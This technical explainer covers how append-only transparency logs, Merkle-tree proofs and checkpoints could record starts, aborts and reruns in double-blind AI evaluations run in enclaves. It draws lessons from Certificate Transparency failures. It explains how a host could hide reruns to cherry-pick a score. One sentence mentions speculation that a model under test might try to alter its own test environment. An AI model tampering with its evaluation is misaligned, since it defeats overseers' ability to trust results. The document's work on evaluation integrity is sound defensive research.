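# Transparency logs and confidential ledgers for recording AI evaluation events

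## Why a joint evaluation needs a shared record

A transparency log is an append-only list whose operator can prove that an entry is in it and that nobody has removed one. The best-known logs expose website certificates that should never have been issued. A confidential ledger is an append-only log whose software runs on protected hardware, so the operator cannot read private entries or alter them unnoticed. Either could record which tests people planned to run on an AI model, when each run began, whether it finished, and who received the result.

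Two organisations need a shared record when they test a model together without trusting each other. A company will not hand over its model's weights (the numbers that training produces). An evaluator, perhaps a government institute, will not disclose its questions, because the company might train on them, even if only by accident. They can now run the test anyway on a computer with hardware-protected memory. But one of them has to host that computer, and the host can switch it off, start again and report only the run it likes. A log of every start and stop would expose this, provided that neither side could delete entries and that the entries revealed nothing about the model, the questions or the scores.

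### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same one. Changing one comma in a thousand-page test plan will almost certainly change its hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of its plan in March, release the plan itself in June, and let anyone recompute the hash to check that the two match.

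A digital signature ties a statement to a signer. The signer makes signatures with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key that others use to check them. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient of signed data can detect unauthorised changes, identify the signer, and use the signature as evidence before a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown it. But the recipient cannot tell from a signature whether the signer withheld other statements. A signer can also sign two contradictory statements and give each to a different reader.

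### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything on it, and can fake the work by running a different program and sending back its output. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware protects from the machine's own operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how chips with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology provide this protection. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time an enclave launches, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. An operator who pulls out the memory modules gets only encrypted data. The protection fails if the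 factory secrets leak, or if the operator and the manufacturer collude.

Encryption alone would not help if the software inside the enclave copied the secrets out, so outsiders need to know what is running. They learn this through measurement and attestation. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The resulting hash of the enclave's software and configuration is its measurement. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, and this signed report is called the attestation. The report also includes a public key that the enclave generated at boot, which lets a user confirm that an encrypted connection ends inside this enclave.

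A measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to source code. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-identical program and hence the same hash. Before sending any data, a careful user checks that the chain of signatures leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the expected one, and that the report includes a random number the user has just supplied, which prevents an old report from being reused. Some of the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so the user has to trust the manufacturer about them.

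Attestation establishes which software is running in one enclave at one moment. A second launch of the same software produces the same measurement and an equally valid attestation. Each launch has a different boot-time key, so a person with both reports can tell that there were two launches, but a person with only one report has no way to learn that the other exists.

### How a double-blind evaluation runs

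OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea across two organisations in 2024, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes what was in effect a rehearsal. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor with confidential-computing support, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The exercise took 28 minutes, and people spent all but 71 seconds of that working out and approving what to run.

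An evaluation involving real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts that Google could not see. One set of prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot drew on a reserve that no model had processed, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) handled the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

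The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out for such a test goes like this:

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree to work together, and each gathers its private material: weights and the code that runs the model on one side, prompts and grading code on the other.
2. One of them launches an enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two codebases have to fit closely together, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to develop against.
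5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. A party may black out portions, in which case the software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approvals are in, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or to both, as they chose beforehand.

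The pilot did not fully meet this scheme. The engineers could not rebuild Gemini's serving code entirely from open components, and AVERI knowingly accepted that some of it would go uninspected. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual operating system builds, because those builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report. Google was therefore the model owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification path, which matters when choosing who should operate a log.

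Others are building similar arrangements. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight H200 processors. The slowdown from confidential computing was between 33 and 38% when the model's internal activations were read as it ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who write as vendors of the platform, offer both parties cryptographic proof of exactly what ran, but this does not by itself show how many times it ran.

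### The host's one privilege

Trask and colleagues write that in step 2 the hosting party gains "one special privilege", the ability to turn the enclave off, and no other. They seem right that the host gains no power to read secrets or alter code, but its ability to turn the enclave off matters a good deal for the credibility of a result.

Suppose the model owner hosts the enclave, and the parties have agreed that both will receive the score. The owner's copy arrives first, the score is bad, and the owner cuts the power before the evaluator's copy is sent. The owner then reports a crash and proposes another run. Because the memory key was lost with the first enclave, the evaluator has to upload its prompts again, so it knows there was a restart but not whether the first run had already produced a score. If it later complains of four suspicious crashes, it has only its own notes to set against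 the host's.

Third parties, such as a regulator or customer reading the final attested result, are worse off because they were not on the call and see only one clean run. The evaluator may not be a reliable witness either, since it could be the host itself, be paid by the model owner, or want a particular headline. In the AVERI test, the evaluator received the model's answers and Google did not, so Google could not have picked a run by its score on its own, even if it had hosted the enclave. An evaluator in that position could pick runs this way, though nothing suggests that anyone did so in the pilot.

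Automation will make this harder to notice. Trask and colleagues want the human effort in each evaluation to fall to nearly zero, a sensible goal given how the 28 minutes were spent in 2024. But if a program releases the prompts to any enclave that presents the right measurement, a host can launch ten enclaves in an afternoon without anyone at the evaluator's office knowing.

Neither the technical paper nor Google DeepMind's announcement describes a shared log of starts, aborts and restarts. Nor does *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the account by OpenMined, which makes the software. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal did receive what OpenMined called a distributed log, in which they could review the actions recorded within the project. OpenMined did not claim that this log would reveal tampering, or that it covered an enclave that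 somebody had switched off and launched again. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), an outside account of that rehearsal, lists among possible future features a check against owners who cheat an audit by deleting a model's prediction logs or swapping the audited model for another. People close to this work have therefore seen the general problem, but the published designs leave open how to record aborts and restarts.

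### What hidden reruns do to a result

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy safety test. The chance that it fails ten independent runs in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so its owner has about an 89% chance of getting at least one pass. If the other runs stay hidden, outsiders see only that pass.

The same arithmetic ruins a test that looks strict. Let an unfit model pass by luck only 5% of the time:

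| Independent runs, best one reported | Chance of a pass at 20% per run | Chance of a pass at 5% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 27 | 99.8% | 75% |

A reader who knows that there were ten runs can correct for the repeated tries. Dividing the tolerable 5% error rate by ten gives 0.5% per run. At that level, an unfit model has at most a 5% chance of passing even once in ten tries, whether or not the runs are independent. If scores follow a bell curve, this means moving the pass mark from about 1.6 to about 2.6 standard deviations above the unfit model's average. This correction requires the number of runs but not the other nine scores, so a confidential record can be useful even if it reveals only that each run took place.

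The 89% figure assumes independent runs, and real reruns often won't be independent. If a model always gives the same answers to the same prompts and the grader is fixed, every run produces the same score, and the owner gains nothing from repeating the test. Scores can vary when the model samples its answers at random, when the grader is itself a model, or when each run draws new prompts. MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" in AILuminate outcomes and attributes it to the last two. An owner can also make scores vary by changing the model slightly between runs.

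Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides a well-documented case of this. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The researchers could not see the variants' scores, so it is only an inference, though a natural one, that Meta used the site to choose the best. To measure how much such testing can help, they submitted two identical copies of one small model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two differing versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

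The site's operator, LMArena, disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. That overlap does not really answer the complaint, since a developer who tests many times and keeps the best score is benefiting from noise. The shrinking advantage is a good argument for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes after release. But in a sealed test, the enclave shuts down when the run ends, so no new data corrects the chosen score.

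Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to end retraction. Arena has only partly done so. Under the rules dated 30 April 2026 in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a variant partway through. But once a test of an already public model has begun, nobody can pause or stop it, and the score is published whatever it is. A joint evaluation needs something like this rule for public models, except that the score itself may have to stay secret.

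The party being tested may also be tempted to seek a low score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival states use protected chips to prove to each other that a model scores below some limit on a capability test, without revealing the model. A state tempted to cheat would rerun the test until its model scored below the limit.

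### What the record should hold

Six events in the life of an evaluation deserve an entry.

| Event | What the entry settles | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan registered | The model, questions, code, pass mark and permitted number of runs, each fixed by a hash | Somebody moves the pass mark after seeing a score |
| Run authorised | Both parties' approval of this run under that plan | A host reuses an old approval for extra runs |
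| Run started | Which enclave began work, with its measurement and boot-time key | A failed run vanishes entirely |
| Run closed without completion | That the run ended early, and the reason if anyone knows it | An abort remains an unexplained gap |
| Run completed | That a result exists, before anyone outside has it | A host sees a bad score and calls the run a crash |
| Result released | Which result went out, to whom and when | A party denies having received it, or shows a different one |

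Whether a run finished or ended early affects the arithmetic above. If a machine failed while loading the weights, the model never had a chance to pass, and counting the run as a try would penalize an honest host for bad hardware. A run that stopped one second after producing a score should count in full. Some early endings also matter for safety. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. An evaluator would badly want to know about such a halt, but from outside it could look just like a power cut.

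An enclave that loses power cannot write its own closing entry, so either another party has to write it or readers have to treat a start entry without a closing entry as an abort.

For these entries to settle a dispute, the record needs six properties. Integrity means that nobody can alter an entry or forge one in another party's name; hashes and signatures provide most of this. Append-only growth means that entries can only be added, so a reader who saw the log on Monday can use short proofs built from hashes to check on Friday that Monday's entries are all still there in the same order. All readers must also see the same record. Otherwise its operator could show the evaluator a history with two aborted runs and the regulator a history with none, each internally consistent and properly signed. Freshness means that readers get the current log. Without it, the operator could hand out a genuine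 log from last week that ends just before an embarrassing run.

Completeness means that every run is in the log, and it is the hardest of the six to obtain. A log can prove that it has kept what it received, but not that it received everything. Completeness therefore has to come from rules that force events into the log, for instance by withholding the prompts from any enclave whose start is not logged.

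The record must let outsiders count the runs without revealing the weights, the questions or the scores. Even a list of times reveals something, because the length of a run hints at the size of the model or the test. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that AI companies can regard even metadata such as the size of the weights, or of the code that serves them, as highly sensitive. An evaluator may also not want to make public that it spent three nights testing a particular company's model for help with biological weapons.

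## How a Merkle tree log proves that nothing was removed

Even if every entry in a list is signed, whoever keeps the list can drop one entry and the others remain valid. The oldest remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to make it infeasible to backdate a file even with the timestamping service's help. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has run a chain based on their work since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times.

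Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as C_i = H(C_{i−1} || X_i). Here X_i is the new event, H is the hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. To see the rule at work, suppose that one evaluation leaves seven entries:

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| e0 | Plan registered (here this also authorises run 1) |
| e1 | Run 1 started |
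| e2 | Run 1 closed without completion |
| e3 | Run 2 authorised |
| e4 | Run 2 started |
| e5 | Run 2 completed |
| e6 | Result released |

An evaluator who saved C_2 on the day of the abort and now receives C_6 can ask for e3 to e6 and hash them in order, starting from C_2. If the result is C_6, nobody has changed the first three entries. If the operator had changed even one word of e2, C_2 and every later hash would have been different.

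To connect two points on a hash chain, the reader needs every event between them, or at least every hash. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is present takes about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. Their tree-based prototype needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

Hash chains are still used for small logs. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising the actions of AI agents, stores each decision with a sequence number and the previous row's hash, and it can recompute the whole chain on request. An insider with enough privileges could still rewrite the entire table and rebuild every hash, a weakness that Merkle trees share. According to *aiAuthZ*, only a hash stored outside the system would expose the rewrite.

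A chain would be enough for the seven events if the two organisations both read every entry. A tree becomes worthwhile when many companies and evaluators share one log and a regulator wants to check a single evaluation without downloading everyone else's history.

### Building the tree

Ralph Merkle introduced the structure in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Entries sit at the bottom of a tree, each node above them is the hash of its two children, and a single root hash at the top depends on everything below. Details vary between systems, and the version here comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). The Internet Engineering Task Force classes that document as experimental, but its tree is also used outside certificates. *COSE Receipts* (Steele et al., 2026), a standards-track document, reuses it for signed proofs in a compact binary format.

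The definition needs two rules:

```
one entry:      root = H(0x00 || entry)
n > 1 entries:  root = H(0x01 || root of first k || root of the rest)
                where k is the largest power of two smaller than n
```

The symbols 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. (An empty log has the hash of an empty string as its root.)

With seven entries, k is 4, so e0 to e3 go to the left and e4 to e6 to the right. The left half splits evenly into two pairs. The right half has three entries, so k is 2, and e6 is left by itself. Call the leaf hashes L0 to L6, and name each node above them after the first and last entries it covers:

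```
                        R7
                  /            \
            N03                    N46
          /     \                /     \
      N01         N23         N45        L6
     /   \       /   \       /   \       |
    L0   L1     L2   L3     L4   L5      |
    |    |      |    |      |    |       |
    e0   e1     e2   e3     e4   e5      e6
```

For example, L2 = H(0x00 || e2), N23 = H(0x01 || L2 || L3), and R7 = H(0x01 || N03 || N46).

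The two prefixes distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, N01 would be H(L0 || L1), which is also the leaf hash of an entry consisting of L0 followed by L1. An operator could then produce two logs with the same root, one containing the first four events and the other containing just two entries, L0 || L1 and L2 || L3. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, call this gluing part of a tree into a leaf. With the prefixes, a leaf's input always begins with a zero byte and a node's with a one byte, so the two inputs can never be identical.

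Splitting the tree at a power of two reduces the work of adding entries, because the hash of a block of two, four or eight entries never changes once the block is full. If an eighth entry arrives, the operator has to recompute hashes on the right-hand side, but N01, N23, N45 and N03 stay the same. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an introduction to the design, calls such hashes permanent and the others, like N46 and R7, ephemeral. An operator who stores the permanent hashes writes slightly under two new ones per entry on average. The number of entries also determines the tree's shape, so a reader who knows the size knows where every hash belongs.

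### Proving that the aborted run is in the log

Suppose a regulator holds R7 and the evaluator gives it e2, the record of the abort. To check whether e2 is the third entry under that root, the regulator could download all seven entries and rebuild the tree, but it needs only the hashes it cannot compute itself.

From e2 the regulator can compute L2. To go up one level it needs L2's neighbour, L3. That gives N23, whose neighbour is N01. Together they give N03, whose neighbour is N46. The inclusion proof is therefore [L3, N01, N46], and the regulator checks it as follows:

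```
L2  = H(0x00 || e2)
N23 = H(0x01 || L2  || L3)     L3 from the proof
N03 = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)    N01 from the proof
R7  = H(0x01 || N03 || N46)    N46 from the proof
```

If the last line matches the root the regulator already holds, e2 is in the log. The order within each line matters because swapping left and right changes the hash. The regulator works out the order from the entry's position and the log's size, so the proof doesn't have to include it. The proof contains only hashes, so the regulator learns nothing directly from it about the other six events.

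### Proving that the new log contains the old one

An inclusion proof applies to one log at one moment. To find out whether anyone has changed or removed entries since then, a reader has to compare the log's state at two moments.

Suppose the evaluator saved the root on the day of the abort, when the log had three entries. With n = 3 the split is 2 and 1, so that root was R3 = H(0x01 || N01 || L2). Later the operator presents R7, and the evaluator wants proof that the first three of the seven entries are the same three, in the same order.

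The operator has to supply hashes from which the evaluator can rebuild both roots. R3 needs N01 and L2. To get from those to R7, the evaluator also needs L3, to complete N23, and N46 for the right-hand side. So the consistency proof is [L2, L3, N01, N46]. The evaluator first rebuilds the old root:

```
R3  = H(0x01 || N01 || L2)
```

It then rebuilds the new one, using the same L2 and N01:

```
N23 = H(0x01 || L2  || L3)
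N03 = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)
R7  = H(0x01 || N03 || N46)
```

If both results match the roots the operator published, the old log is a prefix of the new one. The evaluator can check this without seeing e3 to e6, and can then discard R3 and keep R7.

Laurie and colleagues work through a seven-leaf tree of the same shape, using letters for the hashes. Their c, d, g and l are L2, L3, N01 and N46 here. Their proof from size 3 to size 7 is [c, d, g, l], the same four hashes in the same order as here. Their inclusion proof for the fourth entry is [c, g, l]. The third entry is its sibling, so its proof has d in place of c, which matches the [L3, N01, N46] above. The proof from size 4 to size 7 needs only l, because the root of the four-entry log is itself a node in the new tree and the reader already has it.

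### What happens when the operator cheats

Suppose the host regrets the aborted run and persuades the log's operator to replace e2 with a more flattering entry. The new entry has a different leaf hash, L2*, and the operator publishes a new root, R7*, computed using that hash. The evaluator, who still holds R3, asks for a consistency proof.

The operator now has to choose the first hash in the proof. If it sends the original L2, the evaluator calculates R3 correctly but gets R7 instead of R7* for the new root. If it sends L2*, the new root matches but the old one doesn't. Changing other hashes in the proof doesn't help unless the operator can find two different inputs with the same hash.

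Deleting e2 fails in much the same way. The later entries move one place to the left, so e3 becomes the third entry and L3 sits where L2 was, but the evaluator's old root was computed with L2 in that place. The operator also cannot produce an inclusion proof for e2 under the new root if someone who kept a copy of the entry asks for one.

Dowling and colleagues proved that these failures are general. If an operator manages to pass off two different lists under one root, give a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the list, or link two roots with a consistency proof although the first list is not a prefix of the second, a modest amount of extra computation turns that cheat into a collision in the underlying hash function. The guarantee is therefore as good as the hash function. SHA-1 looked reasonable in 1995, but researchers demonstrated a practical collision in 2017. A log cannot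 change its hash function partway through its life, so Laurie and colleagues' rules require the operator of a log with an ageing hash function to freeze it and start another.

This protection begins only when someone outside has saved a root that covers the entry. If the evaluator's last saved root dates from just after run 1 began, when the log had two entries, that root is N01, which does not depend on e2. The operator can then rewrite e2, and the consistency proof from size 2 to size 7 will still pass. A host who wants to hide an abort therefore has to change the log before anyone else saves a root that covers the abort.

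Crosby and Wallach deal with this by requiring whoever submits an event to pass the resulting signed root to auditors immediately, so that the submitter cannot later conspire with the operator to undo the event. Their scheme also needs at least one auditor that nobody can corrupt. They warn that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper freely with the events under it. For a joint evaluation, saving the root once a week would be too infrequent, since the evaluation can be aborted and restarted within minutes.

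### How large the proofs are

Each level of the tree adds at most one hash to an inclusion proof, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. An inclusion proof therefore takes at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up. Laurie and colleagues put the limit for a consistency proof at one more than that. With SHA-256, which produces hashes of 32 bytes, the sizes are as follows:

| Entries | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most | Inclusion by hash chain, on average |
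|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 hashes (96 bytes) | 4 hashes (128 bytes) | about 4 hashes |
| 1,000 | 10 hashes (320 bytes) | 11 hashes (352 bytes) | 500 hashes (16 KB) |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes (960 bytes) | 31 hashes (992 bytes) | 500 million hashes (16 GB) |

Crosby and Wallach's 3 KB figure is larger than these partly because their proofs trace paths to two entries instead of one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* uses only permanent hashes, which are easier to cache but make its proofs longer, up to two or three times log2(n) hashes. Neither difference matters much in practice.

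Running the log also takes little compute. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. An evaluation programme with thousands of runs a day would come nowhere near this, so computing load is not a good reason to leave out aborted runs.

### Checkpoints

A bare root hash does not identify who published it, so an operator could deny having issued it. Logs therefore publish a signed version, which Laurie and colleagues call a signed tree head and many newer systems call a checkpoint. The specification *Transparency Log Checkpoints* defines a plain-text format with three required lines and a signature. For the seven-entry log it might look like this:

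```
evals.example/joint-log
7
[R7, in base64]

— evals.example/joint-log [signature, in base64]
```

The first line of a checkpoint, called the origin, identifies the log. The second line gives the number of entries, which a reader needs to know the tree's shape and check a proof. The third gives the root hash. TrustFabric's *Checkpoint format* (2025), a description by a team that writes log software, explains that without the origin, two empty logs, or two logs with the same contents, would sign identical checkpoints.

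The operator signs only about a hundred characters of text, but signing these lines commits it to every entry up to that size, in that order. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* also forbids a log from signing any checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it has already signed, meaning that nobody can construct a consistency proof between the two.

If an operator breaks this rule, its signatures become evidence against it. Two signed checkpoints with the same origin and size but different roots are enough to show a regulator that the operator cheated. When the sizes differ, failure to produce a consistency proof is weaker evidence, because the operator can blame a server fault. But an evaluator that has the signed checkpoint for R3 and a full copy of the seven entries under the later checkpoint can compute the root of the first three entries, show that it isn't R3, and let anyone repeat the calculation.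 The operator could then only claim that somebody stole its signing key.

The signature scheme matters for records that people may dispute years later. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* now recommends, but does not require, ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes a procedure in which a reader stores only the log's latest size and root. When the reader needs a newer entry, its software fetches the current checkpoint and requests a consistency proof from the saved one. If the proof fails, the software stops with a prominent error. Otherwise, it replaces the saved values and then checks the entry itself. An evaluator's software could easily do this before and after every run.

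### What the mathematics leaves open

The proofs treat an entry as an arbitrary string of bytes, so they also work for a false one. If the host kills run 1 after seeing a bad score and e2 records the cause as a power failure, e2 will always verify. A false entry is still useful in one respect, because its author can't change it undetected when contrary evidence turns up.

The tree cannot show that the log is complete either. If the host had left out e1 and e2, the log would hold five entries, and its root and proofs would still be valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes testing a claim that an AI agent's log is complete by comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the delivery log of a mail server that all its emails must pass through. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses hash chains and Merkle proofs to record what AI agents do,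 and it lists completeness as a non-goal, which seems honest for a recorder by itself.

The proofs also cannot stop an operator from showing the evaluator and the regulator different histories, which is known as a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade their checks this way, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party until some other mechanism detects the split view. The operator has to maintain both histories indefinitely, because each reader will require later checkpoints to extend the one it has saved. The two readers can detect the split view by comparing checkpoints.

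Finally, a valid checkpoint may be old. The three-line format contains no date, so a checkpoint for size 3 looks the same a year later. Laurie and colleagues' signed tree heads contain a timestamp, and a log must sign a new tree head at regular intervals even when no entries arrive. But the operator sets the timestamp, so it could sign R3 again with today's date and hide the last four entries. Every consistency check would pass, because the three-entry log is a prefix of the seven-entry one. Only a reader who had already seen a larger checkpoint with an earlier date would notice that the log had shrunk.

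## Certificate Transparency: promises, monitors and gossip

Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates, is the largest system of this kind in use. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as a bank's. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can sign one, and a browser ordinarily accepts any authority's signature for any domain. An attacker therefore needs only one careless or dishonest authority to impersonate the bank. The bank might never find out, because the attacker shows the false certificate only to the victims. A host can hide reruns of an evaluation in a similar way, by showing others only the runs it chooses.

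### How a certificate reaches a log

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describe the procedure that authorities, log operators and browsers follow today:

1. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then draws up a precertificate, which has all the fields of the final certificate but which browsers do not accept.
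2. The authority submits the precertificate to two or more logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within the maximum merge delay, typically up to 24 hours.
4. The authority embeds the promises in the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.
5. A visitor's browser checks the authority's signature and the promises, and rejects the certificate if it carries too few promises from logs the browser trusts.
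6. Monitors download every new entry, check that the log only grows, and alert domain owners to certificates for their names.

A monitor can detect a certificate issued for a bank's domain, but it cannot determine whether the bank requested it. Only the domain's owner knows that, so the owner has to run a monitor or subscribe to one.

The arrangement depends on the browser refusing unlogged certificates in step 5. An authority that skips the logs sells certificates that browsers reject, and an attacker who wants browsers to accept a false certificate has to log it, where the bank can find it. AI evaluations differ because an unlogged run could still be very useful to a host, which might learn the score and then decide whether to repeat the test with logging. Somebody therefore has to prevent unlogged runs by withholding the prompts or the weights beforehand, because refusing the result afterwards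 would be too late.

The best-known detection came in 2015, when Google's monitor found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Google had not authorised. The issuer was Symantec, then a major certificate authority. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, recounts that Google first required Symantec to log every certificate it issued, and that all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec after further misconduct came to light. The log supplied only the evidence. Google also had to be watching the logs for certificates issued for its own domains, and browser makers had to be willing to punish a large company.

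### How logs have failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. Ayer founded SSLMate and has operated a monitor for years. A failure is fatal if it forces the log into retirement.

| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator never added a promised certificate | 6 | 6 |
| Operator signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
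| Operator added certificates after the maximum merge delay | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise of the private key | 1 | 1 |

A security breach was the root cause of only one of the 23. Six came from what Ayer calls asynchronous merging, in which the software signs the promise before adding the entry, and four more probably did too. Nobody appears to have caught an operator cheating on purpose. This is mildly reassuring, but such a count would miss a well-targeted split view.

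Accidents have produced the same evidence that cheating would. In 2016 the Basque certificate authority Izenpe was found to be using one signing key for both its real log and a test log, so two conflicting trees carried valid signatures from the same log. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that this had to count as incontrovertible proof of misbehaviour, because otherwise any operator could explain away a split view by claiming that one checkpoint came from somewhere else. Chrome's developers agreed in substance, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, disqualified the log while accepting that the shared key was the cause. The following year an Amazon storage outage hit a log run by the security company Venafi. According to Topletz (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, the log published inconsistent checkpoints after its data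 was automatically restored, although no certificates were lost.

Smaller faults have also ended logs. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traces one log's end to a single flipped bit in a leaf hash. The operator could have repaired it only by finding an entry that hashes to the damaged value, which is infeasible. In 2025, a bug in TesseraCT, Google's new log software, put wrong data into two entries of a log called halloumi2026h2, at positions 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. The log's operator, IPng Networks, retired it on 8 September and started a replacement, according to its own page, *Certificate Transparency* (2025). An evaluation log therefore needs software that checks entries before adding them, and a way to add corrections as new entries.

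The one security breach affected a log run by DigiCert, another certificate authority. On 2 May 2020 an attacker entered its servers through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing server configurations. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) doubted that the attacker had taken the log's signing key, because the intruder was openly running other services and seemed not to know what was there. But DigiCert could not rule out the theft, so it treated the key as stolen. Anyone with the key could have signed promises for certificates that would never appear in the log, or signed a second history of the whole log.

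Chrome retired the log within weeks without breaking any websites. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explains that Chrome cannot tell accidental from intentional misbehaviour and so responds to both in nearly the same way. Chrome requires promises from several logs so that it can be this strict, and every certificate with an embedded promise from the DigiCert log also had one from another log in good standing. Two companies testing a model could easily copy this by sending each entry to two logs run by different operators. They would also need to agree in advance what happens to a pending evaluation if one log fails.

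The merge delay is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for certificates. *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Ayer, 2025) reports that an entry timestamped 05:02 on 13 July 2025 was still not covered by the log's checkpoint of 00:58 on 15 July, almost 44 hours later. This breach was not fatal, and a day or two seldom matters much for certificates. But a host could start and abandon a dozen evaluations in 24 hours, before the first had to appear in the log. Sigsum, a design for logging signed checksums, avoids the problem by not issuing promises of later inclusion. Instead, the submitter waits until the entry is in the tree and independent parties have signed the checkpoint, which can take five to ten minutes. Its designers acknowledge that this rules out instant certificate issuance, but the wait should be acceptable for an evaluation that takes days to arrange.

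### The system in 2026

Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce Certificate Transparency, but none checks for itself that a certificate is in a log. A browser checks that a log operator signed a promise to include the certificate, but not that the operator kept it. The browsers' published policies require two promises from different logs, or three for certificates valid longer than 180 days. Each browser trusts only seven or eight log operators, and the lists are nearly the same. Treitz and Künnemann know of no implementation that has adopted version 2 of the standard, by Laurie and colleagues, but version 1 uses the same kind of Merkle tree.

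Operators have meanwhile been moving to tile-based logs, which publish the tree as small fixed files, called tiles, that any web server can store and deliver. Readers assemble their own proofs from the tiles. *Introducing TesseraCT Alpha* (Boneff, 2025) announced an early release of Google's tile-based software in August 2025. *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026) found that by March 2026 most tile-based logs ran either TesseraCT or a program called Sunlight. Cloudflare had written a third implementation, but Chrome had rejected its logs for the time being because they were intermittently unavailable. Much of the system therefore depends on only two programs, and the halloumi2026h2 bug was in one of them.

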